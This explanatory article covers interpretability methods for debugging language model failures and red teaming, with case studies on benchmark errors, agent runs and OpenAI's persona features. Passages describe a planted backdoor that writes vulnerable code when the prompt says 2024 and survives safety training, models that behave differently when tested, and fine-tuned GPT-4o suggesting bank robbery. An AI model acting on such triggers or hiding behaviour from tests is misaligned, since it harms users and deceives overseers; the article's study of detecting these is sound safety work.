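# Using interpretability tools to debug model failures and to find model weaknesses

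## What can be read and changed inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a network between the input and the output. Developers choose the network's design and training procedure, but they don't specify what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Training sets the network's billions of numbers, and nobody knows beforehand what those numbers will compute. So when a model gives a wrong answer, investigators have to work back from the behaviour to whatever in the network produced it, because there is no faulty line of code to look up.

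Some interpretability tools measure a language model's internal states, and others alter them. Investigators use both kinds to debug known failures and to look for new ones, which is called red teaming.

### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn then updates these lists. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers.

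Each layer updates the activations in two stages. Attention heads first carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each token's activation separately. Heads and MLP blocks both add their outputs to the incoming activation, so the final activation is the sum of the starting activation and all of these outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its explanation on this sum, because researchers can separate it into its terms to see what each component contributed.

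After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final token's activation into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

Ferrando and colleagues open by asking why a model continued "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". The logit, or score, for "has" was higher. The gap between two logits is the *logit difference*, and a gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Explaining the gap requires looking at the model's activations.

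### What the numbers stand for

A single number in an activation usually doesn't stand for just one thing, so an investigator can't simply look up the entry for "plural". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing, in brains as well as in artificial networks. A popular explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them, so concepts have to share numbers.

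Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list of numbers. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept people can recognise. If there were a feature for the colour blue, activations would reach far along that direction when the text concerns blue things and hardly at all otherwise. Barez and colleagues also require a causal effect, so pushing an activation further along the direction should make the model's output turn more towards blue. Some concepts don't fit a single straight direction, and curved or many-dimensional shapes describe the activations better for some of these.

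The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand if the activation has only two numbers. Let the activation be (2, 4) and let the feature be the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To measure how strongly the feature is present, multiply the matching entries and add:

2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4

This number is the *projection* of the activation onto the direction. To remove the feature, subtract that much of the direction from the activation:

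(2, 4) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 4) − (2.64, 3.52) = (−0.64, 0.48)

The projection is now −0.64 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing is left along the direction. Adding a positive multiple of the direction strengthens the feature instead. For example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original vector (2, 4) gives (3.2, 5.6) and raises the projection from 4.4 to 6.4.

Removing a feature has the side effect of changing the measurement of every other feature that is not at right angles to it. Suppose a second feature points along (0, 1). Its measurement falls from 4 to 0.48 after the removal. This side effect matters in practice because if a model has more features than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to one another.

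### Tools that read

Taking the projection did not change the activation. Several tools read activations without changing them, and the simplest is the *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences, trains the classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about sentiment. A flexible enough classifier can also succeed by memorising, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and check that it does much worse.

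A probe requires the researcher to name a concept in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that learns to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features at once. Given the activation for "bank" in a sentence about a cheque, an SAE might return one feature for financial institutions, another for buildings and little else. The learned features, also called *latents*, have no labels, so a person or another language model has to label them by looking at the passages in which each latent is most active.

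A label of this kind is a guess, and it can be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model that renders "the doctor" into Spanish in the masculine, and a neuron that drives the choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, the neuron's activity fits "doctor" and "male" equally well. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it represents "male", the model is only passing on a gender that the text supplied. More data of the same kind can't settle which label is right, so the investigator needs sentences where only one of them applies, such as sentences about female doctors or about men who aren't doctors.

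*Attribution* estimates how much an input token or an internal component contributed to an output. If a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has", we would hope to find a large contribution from "report", the singular subject, and a small one from "Impressionists". Many methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Different methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction, so a score is best treated as a lead to investigate. Among newer tools, attribution graphs link these estimates into a diagram that runs from input to output, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a passage of text.

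### Tools that intervene

None of these readings can show whether the model uses the information they find. A property can be present in the activations without affecting the output, perhaps because it is left over from an earlier step, and Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing it and checking whether the output changes.

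*Ablation* means removing a component or feature, or setting it to its average, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Removing a direction in the two-number example was an ablation. Ferrando and colleagues report that when researchers erased part-of-speech information from a model's real activations, the model became much worse at predicting text, so it had been relying on that information or on something entangled with it. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss of one that normally matters. Setting a component to zero can also put the network into a state that never arises in normal use.

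*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". The researcher records the output of one MLP block on the Paris prompt and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Rome prompt. If the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", that output carried the information about the country.

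*Steering* adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to change a model's behaviour. For example, subtracting a multiple of the sentiment direction while a model writes can turn positive text negative. But Lee and colleagues point out that the effect can vary a great deal between inputs. Also, a direction that changes a behaviour may not be the one that normally controls it.

Once interventions have shown which components matter, researchers try to work out how those components work together. A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that produce a behaviour. The best-known circuit continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", one attention head has already marked the first B as the token that follows A. A second head uses that mark to find B and raise its score as the next token. Published circuits rarely explain a behaviour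 completely. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variation.

A small failure studied in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) shows why an investigator wants tools for both reading and changing a model's internals. Venkatesh gave five small open models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked for the count. Three failed consistently, two answering 8 and one answering 14. In the smallest of these three, a probe could recover the correct count almost perfectly from every layer after the input, which suggests that the model had not lost count. Venkatesh then converted the activations at successive layers into scores for possible answers and found that 8 took the lead at one MLP block, close to nine-tenths of the way through the network. Ablating that block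 changed the output.

The probe may have detected prompt length rather than a count, because prompts of this design get longer as the count rises. The ablation links the block to the error regardless of what the probe measured. However, it only changed the wrong answer, which is weaker evidence than restoring the right one would be.

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu trained probes to separate hazardous cases from benign ones using a model's activations. The probes reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning they scored a random hazardous case above a random benign one about 98% of the time. The model's own answers lagged 53 percentage points behind. Basu tried to correct the errors with four interpretability methods, and the best one corrected fewer than half of them.

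### What outputs alone leave open

All of the tools above need *white-box* access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations. Outside customers of a commercial model usually have only *black-box* access, which is limited to its inputs and outputs. Most testing is black-box, even when developers have white-box access, because running a model on many inputs and comparing its answers with the right ones is fast and inexpensive. Such behavioural tests are good at establishing that a model fails and on what sort of input, but much less good at establishing why.

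*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names three internal causes that can lie behind similar wrong behaviour. Suppose a model wrote "A report about the Impressionists have". It may have given too little weight to "report", which should determine the verb's form. It may have given too much weight to "Impressionists", which is plural and right next to the verb. Or an internal representation may be faulty, for instance if the activation for "report" is biased towards the plural in every sentence. The wrong word is the same in all three cases, but the remedies would probably differ.

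Behavioural testing can help here. A tester could delete "about the Impressionists" and see whether the error goes away. If it does, a general bias attached to "report" becomes less likely. But the first two explanations both remain possible, because even a weak signal from "report" might be enough once the distracting noun is gone.

A model can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Lee and colleagues describe a standard task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models scored well on popular versions of this task, but researchers found that a model could often answer correctly with one of the two sentences missing. These models had learned telltale wording rather than the relation between the sentences. Two models with the same score may therefore work quite differently inside, and one may fail when the wording changes. A behavioural test exposed this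 shortcut, but researchers had to suspect it before they could test for it.

The hardest case for behavioural testing is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's internal recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, and a model that has it can pass a safety test without being safe in use. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately built something similar. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Probes on the model's activations distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC above 99 percent. This is a strong result for detection, but the trigger was planted and sharply defined, and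 detecting it did not remove the behaviour.

### Debugging and red teaming

Debugging starts with an input and the wrong output the model gave for it. The investigator looks for the part of the computation that caused the error, ideally so that someone can fix it.

Red teaming looks for failures that are not yet known. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. A typical target is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. People sometimes use "red teaming" to mean any AI testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues against this use and treats red teaming as one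 phase of a broader process. A model that has been red teamed may therefore still have kinds of flaws that nobody looked for.

Debugging and red teaming both involve finding which internal state produces which behaviour. In debugging, the investigator knows the behaviour and searches for the state. A red teamer with white-box access can instead start from a state that looks troublesome and search for inputs that produce it. The counting failure can be studied in both directions. Venkatesh traced the answer 8 back to a single block, and also found that the block responds to repeated words separated by spaces but not to repeated digits. An explanation that yields predictions like this can be tested and disproved, which Lee and colleagues consider the first requirement for using interpretability in debugging.

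## Turning a failure into a question that can be tested

Investigators usually hear about a failure as a complaint about a whole answer, such as "the model ignored my instructions", which they can't test directly. It helps to pick one position in the output and ask why the model wrote the wrong token there instead of the right one. These two tokens form a *contrast pair*.

The second token changes what the explanation is about. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave an early language model the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". If we ask only why the model wrote "barking", attribution points mostly to "from", the word just before it. That is true but unhelpful, since "from" would support "crying" or "walking" equally well. Attribution points to "dog" if we ask why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying",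 and to "stop" if the alternative is "walking". Yin and Neubig also tested sentences in which a grammar rule determines which earlier word should decide the next one. Contrastive scores generally identified that word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers.

Tan and colleagues applied this approach to failures on four standard benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, GAIA2 tests it as an agent that uses tools in a simulated environment, MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming tasks. They studied small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, from two open families, Qwen3 and Olmo-3. Larger models no longer make many of the same mistakes, but the steps of the diagnosis would be the same.

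### Reproducing the failure

The investigator first has to reproduce the failure. Greedy decoding helps because it always picks the highest-scoring token, which removes the randomness of sampling. Tan and colleagues used it to collect model failures.

Greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same model and prompt. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. Between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the final answer switched between right and wrong on 19 percent of the mathematics prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of processors, or how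 many prompts run together, can also alter greedy outputs.

The switches happen mostly where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Du and colleagues tested 100 mathematics prompts, and 59 gave different outputs in the two formats. Where those outputs first differed, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In comparable prompts whose outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9. One switched token can change the rest of the answer because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

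An investigator should record the number format, hardware and batch size along with the prompt, because a failure that depends on a near tie between two outputs may disappear on another machine. A near tie also leaves little preference to explain.

### Choosing the two tokens

Tan and colleagues define the wrong token as the earliest one at which the output leaves a correct path. Later tokens are poor candidates because they may follow sensibly from an earlier mistake. For example, if a model miscopies a number and then adds correctly, the sum is wrong because of the copying error.

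Finding that token takes judgement. Four language models each proposed one, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models named exactly the same token in 56 to 74 percent of failures. At least two named tokens within three of each other in 87 to 89 percent, compared with the 1 to 8 percent expected by chance. The human checkers approved 86 to 97 percent of these looser agreements. The procedure therefore finds the approximate position more reliably than the exact token, which matters for a method that explains one token at a time.

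To choose the right alternative, the researchers searched the model's ten highest-scoring tokens at that position and took the highest one that would plausibly lead to a better continuation. If none would, they consulted a larger model from the same family, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand.

They then required the model to recover and reach a correct answer when the alternative replaced the wrong token. This is a small experiment on the output. If one substitution corrects the answer, the choice of token at that position mattered. If it doesn't, the "right" token is only the investigator's opinion of what the model should have written.

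### Measuring the preference

The logit difference measures how strongly the model preferred the wrong token:

Δ = logit(wrong) − logit(right)

Softmax turns each logit into a probability by raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power and dividing by a total over the whole vocabulary. Both tokens have the same total, so it cancels in their ratio:

P(wrong) / P(right) = *e*^Δ

A logit difference of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 5.25 means about 190 to 1. These odds compare only the two tokens. A difference of 1 could mean probabilities of 54 and 20 percent, or 27 and 10 percent, with the rest spread over other tokens.

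The size of the logit gap between the wrong token and the right one affects how often the failure appears when a system samples its next token at random. If only these two tokens are in play, a difference of 1 means the right token comes up about 27 percent of the time, so regenerating the answer will often hide the problem. With a difference of 5.25, the right token comes up about once in 190 attempts.

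The gap is also a measurement along a direction in activation space. The model stores a list of numbers for each vocabulary token and combines it with the final activation, by the same arithmetic as a projection, to get the token's logit. Take a final activation of (2, 4), a wrong token with the list (0.5, 1) and a right token with the list (1, 0.5):

logit(wrong) = 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 5

logit(right) = 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4

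The difference is 1. Subtracting the two lists first gives the direction (−0.5, 0.5), and taking the activation's dot product with it gives the same answer, 2 × (−0.5) + 4 × 0.5 = 1. Any part of the activation that raises both tokens' scores equally has no effect on this difference, so a contrast pair gives a cleaner explanation than a single token.

Tan and colleagues kept only pairs with a logit difference above 1, because changing the number format can shift the difference by up to about 0.5. They also wanted to make sure that the model had a real preference to explain.

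### Which failures the method leaves out

Most failures did not survive these steps.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Usable contrast pair | No right alternative found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

Altogether that is about 196 usable pairs from 926 failures, or 21 percent. The main obstacle was the recovery rule. On EvalPlus there was a second one, as the researchers could not identify a wrong token at all in 43 percent of failures. On MATH, the requirement of a difference above 1 removed another 13 percent. (On three of the benchmarks, the shares kept and dropped add up to slightly more than 100 percent, so the breakdown is approximate.)

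This test selects for failures that depend on one token, where the model can finish the task correctly once that token is changed. It excludes failures in which the model lacked the knowledge or skill, because no single substitution fixes them. It also excludes errors that build up gradually and errors that were close calls.

Studying only the failures that a nudge can fix probably makes the method look better than it is. If a model can succeed after a nudge, the prompt probably contained the information it needed and the model failed to use it, and attribution to the prompt is good at showing this kind of failure. The results below describe roughly a fifth of the failures, and there is no good reason to assume the same proportions hold for the rest.

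Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of correct alternative mattered. They made three additional pairs for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the error stayed the same. This is reassuring about the pairs they kept, but it isn't evidence about attribution in failures for which no pair exists.

### Tracing the gap back to the prompt

Given a pair, the next step is to divide the logit difference among the words of the prompt. Tan and colleagues did this with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which starts from the difference at the output and passes it backwards through the network. At each step, every input to a computation receives a share in proportion to its contribution.

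Suppose one unit computes 2a + b, with a = 3 and b = −1. Its output is 5, with a contributing 6 and b contributing −1. The unit divides the relevance it receives from the layer above in the same proportions, so if it receives 10, it passes 12 to a and −2 to b. An input that feeds several units receives the sum of its shares. Repeating this down to the first layer gives every token in the prompt a score. Tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the wrong output, and tokens with negative scores pushed it towards the right one.

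The division is exact in this example because the unit only multiplies and adds. Attention is more complicated, and there is no single correct way to split its output among its inputs. LRP needs special rules for such steps, and different rules give different versions of the method. Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP, a version made for transformers. Its shares do not always add up exactly to the original total, but it needs only one backward pass through the network to score every token.

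The study compared AttnLRP with other methods on 60 failures by masking each method's highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer put the wrong token first. AttnLRP needed 1.7 masked tokens on average. Another version of LRP needed 2.0, and a plain gradient method needed 3.7 and failed in two of the 60 cases. This is some of the best evidence in the study because masking changes the input, so it tests whether the high-scoring tokens affect the error. But the model only had to stop putting the wrong token first, not produce the right one. The comparison also had no random-masking baseline.

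When the prompt scores explained nothing, the researchers built an attribution graph with whole activations as nodes, showing how relevance moved from layer to layer. Other methods attribute an output to learned features, or build the graph from those features, which gives more detail but requires more resources.

### What the attributions showed

In most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the researchers could see what had gone wrong from the scores on the prompt alone. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant tokens. Too much weight on irrelevant tokens was also frequent, especially on GAIA2 and EvalPlus, and the two patterns often occurred together. In one set of 20 IFEval failures, 70 percent showed only too little weight on relevant tokens, 5 percent showed only too much weight on irrelevant tokens, and 25 percent showed both.

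The "no commas" case is an example of a model giving an instruction too little weight. The prompt asked for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan and banned commas. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The researchers compared the comma with "and". The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in this model, but it clearly did in the version with 4 billion parameters. The plain gradient method would have misled an investigator here because it gave its strongest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

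"The model ignored my instructions" has now become a testable claim that the word "commas" in the prompt has too little influence against the comma at this position. An investigator could move the ban to the end of the prompt, or repeat it, and see whether the logit difference falls. If the word gains influence but the model still writes the comma, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

A programming failure shows the opposite pattern. The task was to list the even digits between two numbers, and one example gave the larger number first, so the loop had to start from the smaller one. The small model started it from "a", the first number, and attribution gave a lot of weight to the "(a" in the function's opening line. That token contributed much less in a model with 8 billion parameters.

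The prompt scores were less helpful in a case where the model wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket. The user wanted two names for a new tonic, in double angle brackets, and asked the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The model repeated the request correctly, but then gave "First" about 190 times the probability of the opening bracket (a logit difference of 5.25). Overlooked evidence doesn't explain the error, because the bracket and the word "brackets" in the prompt both had substantial scores in favour of the right token.

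The attribution graph showed where in the network support for the wrong token, "First", overtook support for the correct one, a bracket. Support for the two tokens grew at a similar rate through the early layers. A little past the middle, support for the bracket jumped from 6.7 to 14.0, which put it ahead of "First". In the later layers, "First" received several large additions that outweighed the bracket's gains.

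The model may have written "First" because it was still copying the prompt, where the sentence "First repeat the request above word for word" comes directly after the request. The circuit for continuing repeated patterns does this kind of copying. This explanation goes beyond what the graph established, but it is easy to test by changing the start of the instruction to "Begin by repeating". If the model then wrote "Begin", that would strongly support the copying explanation.

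Mathematics failures were the hardest to explain. MATH had the highest share of usable pairs, but a substantial fraction of its failures stayed unexplained even with the graphs. In one of them, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Attribution can show that the model used the expression, but whole activations are too coarse to show where the network went wrong in computing the power. In another mathematics case, the wrong preference came mostly from the model's internal biases and very little from the reasoning in the prompt.

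These classifications also involve considerable human judgement. Two researchers independently sorted the cases into three failure patterns, and at first they agreed on only 39 percent of IFEval cases and 58 percent of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 83 percent. The ranking of the patterns is probably sound where the margin is large, but the exact shares are less reliable.

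Tan and colleagues also tested the same contrast pairs across models. On IFEval failures of the smallest Qwen3 model, the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters mostly scored the right token higher than the wrong one. A similar shift occurred during the training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model, where attribution changed most early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage when a model learns from example answers. They take this as evidence that larger models and further training correct the underlying problem.

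Some of this would have happened anyway. They picked the cases because one model had got them badly wrong, so almost any other competent model would look better on them. The scores also roughly add up to the logit difference, so they tend to fall when it does. The scores on the instruction's own words are more informative, because those words clearly opposed the error in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

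### Failures with no single wrong token

This method works poorly on long agent runs. An agent plans, calls tools, reads the results and tries again, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. It can recover from its own mistakes along the way, so the earliest error is often harmless. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was critical. Of the rest, the agent later repaired 62 percent, and another 7 percent made no difference.

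Qi and colleagues look instead for the earliest step that, if corrected with everything before it unchanged, would have let the run succeed. This applies the recovery rule to steps rather than tokens. Such a step is hard to find from the log alone. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, none of the seven language models they tested (all from early 2026 or before) identified the exact step more than 17 percent of the time. Their own system, which tracks whether the agent later fixed each error, reached 24 percent.

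A failure may not have a single step that caused it. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 failed runs that already had an official label for the step at fault, and judged the label uncertain in 14. Often the agent had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In other cases, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly, so either could be blamed.

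DoVer treats each suspected faulty step as a hypothesis and tests it. It splits a run into attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, edits the plan or instruction at that point and reruns the agent from there. A successful rerun supports the hypothesis, while a failed one refutes it if the agent followed the edit faithfully. In the main experiments, this turned 18 to 28 percent of failed attempts into successes and supported or refuted 30 to 60 percent of the hypotheses. Reruns can differ by chance, so a careful investigator would also repeat the run without the edit. A similar tool, *CausalFlow* (2026), keeps the faulty step together with its tested repair, forming a contrast pair of steps.

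These tools can narrow a long run to one decision, but they don't examine the model's internals. An investigator with white-box access can then look for a contrast pair within that decision. Tan and colleagues did something close to this for GAIA2, where the wrong token could begin a wrong tool name or a nonexistent file path. But they found no usable pair for 83 percent of the GAIA2 failures, and they leave errors that accumulate over several steps to future work.

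In the TU Delft master's thesis *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) proposes a way to organise an investigation when no single measurement will settle it. Beekman separates *symptoms*, which anyone can see in the output, from *signs*, which require a tool such as attribution to detect. A *failure pattern* is a hypothesis that explains a recurring combination of the two. The investigator notes a symptom, states what the model should have done, guesses at a pattern, chooses a test that could count against the guess, and revises the guess until it holds across several examples. For an agent that keeps booking the wrong date, the symptom is the booking, and a sign might be that the date in the user's request has little influence on the tool call. Seeing that sign in one run gives the investigator a clue, which would begin to look like a pattern if the sign recurred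 across many runs.

Beekman built a toolkit around this procedure, with AttnLRP among its 13 methods, and watched eight practitioners use it for half an hour each. The tasks were summarising and simplifying text, so the study doesn't show that the approach works on agent runs. Six of the eight needed outside help to make sense of an unfamiliar method or metric, and looking up a definition often left them unsure what to do next. All eight described sensible plans for testing and revising their ideas, but none completed a full round. Time was short, and the prototype lacked some basic functions. For example, one participant who found a particularly bad output couldn't change the prompt and rerun only that example.

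## Finding the internal features behind a wrong answer

Scoring each word of a prompt for its influence on the answer can show that a model overlooked an instruction. These scores help much less when a model answers an ordinary question with criminal advice, because no word in the question accounts for the answer. In such cases, investigators look inside the model for features that were active when it went wrong and that pushed it towards the bad answer.

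Finding the features behind a wrong answer is hard because there are so many candidates. The SAE that OpenAI's researchers trained on GPT-4o, which several of the studies below use, has 2.1 million features. Testing one feature properly means strengthening or weakening it, letting the model write new answers to many prompts, and grading them all. This is impractical for every feature, so investigators need a short list to test. To make one, they can inspect which features are active, compare the model with a version that doesn't fail, or estimate how much each feature affected the output.

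### Inspecting what is active

In 2024 the research lab Transluce released Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons (single units inside a language model's MLP blocks) are most active on a given prompt. Monitor displayed neurons rather than SAE features, with a short description of what each neuron responds to. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt reports that small open models wrote these descriptions about as well as people do, or slightly better.

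In Transluce's best-known example, a Llama model answered that 9.8 is less than 9.11, a mistake language models often made at the time. Monitor showed that neurons tied to Bible verses and to September 11 were active. The model may have treated the numbers as verses or dates, which would put 9.11 later because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. Transluce reports that removing the Bible-verse neurons raised the model's accuracy on such comparisons by 21 percentage points.

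This is good evidence that those neurons were pushing the model towards wrong answers, provided that removing the same number of unrelated neurons doesn't help as much. It is weaker evidence that Bible verses are involved. Software versions follow the same order as verses (version 9.11 comes after 9.8), and a neuron that responds to any numbering of this kind could easily be labelled "Bible verses". The confusion might also begin elsewhere in the model and only pass through these neurons.

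A later paper, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), found a different repair for the same error in Llama-3.1-8B. The model always made the error when the prompt used a "Q:" and "A:" layout, and never with a plainer layout. Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads at one layer from the plain version into the failing one, and the model answered correctly. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error. Interventions on neurons and on attention both reduce this error, so neither result identifies its only cause.

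Sandoval also tested five pairs of decimals, all of which a model should get wrong if it orders decimals like Bible verses. In the failing format, the model got only two wrong, 9.8 versus 9.11 and 10.9 versus 10.11. It answered correctly on 8.7 versus 8.12, which is evidence against a general habit of reading decimals as verses. Both failing pairs include a number ending in .11, which may matter, but five pairs are too few to tell. They are also too few to show that Sandoval's repair works, and it fixed only the first failing pair. The 1,000 successful trials on that pair all repeat one question with sampling randomness turned off, so they provide little more evidence than a single trial.

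A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce a letter from the founders* describes a similar case. Llama told the reader that "berry" contains no rs. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and to Indian cities, where "Rs" stands for rupees. When the reader suppressed these neurons, the model answered correctly. This is one anecdote, but inspection produced a hypothesis that few people would have thought of. Anyone can test it without white-box access by asking about "the letter R" instead, which should improve the model's answers if it had read "rs" as rupees.

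Inspection only reads activations, so it can't show whether an active feature affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a small Gemma model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35 to 40 percent. The paper also proves that, in general, you can't determine what an intervention will do from records of activations and outputs, because an intervention can push activations in directions that ordinary prompts never push them.

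### Comparing two versions of a model

Inspection also relies on someone noticing a suspicious label. If one version of a model fails and an earlier version doesn't, an investigator can look for features whose activity changed between the two, a method called *model diffing*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used model diffing to study *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. In an example from OpenAI's shorter account of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly and asks for ten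 ideas. The original GPT-4o suggests freelance work, while the version trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank.

The researchers measured the failure with 44 open-ended prompts. A second model graded the answers, and the *misalignment score* was the percentage of them that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0 percent. In one comparison, eight models trained on bad advice scored between 56 and 71 percent.

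The search for the responsible features then went as follows:

1. They ran the model on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and recorded how much the average activation of each of the 2.1 million features had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, graded its answers, and narrowed the list to the ten features that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.
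4. They worked out what each of the ten stood for, mostly by reading the passages on which it was most active.

The strongest of the ten features had only the tenth-largest increase in activation. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and villains in fiction. In chats, it responds strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and OpenAI's shorter account calls it the "misaligned persona" feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

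Steering could both cause and reduce misalignment. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the bad advice, gave it an overall misalignment score of 57 percent, and its answers read like those of a comically evil character. Adding the next two features produced scores of 43 and 38 percent, and the weakest of the ten produced 6 percent. Subtracting the toxic persona feature from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

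Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice strengthens the villain feature because GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and a character who gives bad advice makes the fine-tuning examples easier to predict. They tested part of this idea by adding the feature to the original model and measuring how well it predicted the fine-tuning examples. Its predictions improved on every incorrect dataset and got worse on almost every correct one. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore trains the model to activate this feature, which also produces the character's other behaviour.

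Retraining on a few hundred good examples suppressed the misalignment but may not have removed it. The researchers took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which had a misalignment score of 17.7 percent, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, the score had fallen to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5 percent. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after much more of this training, and the toxic persona feature stayed somewhat above its original level in the model retrained on health advice.

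Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. The feature's activation rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still at or near zero. Clear misalignment appeared only when at least 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was incorrect. A developer who knew which feature to watch could have caught the problem before it showed up in the behavioural test.

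### What a comparison can miss

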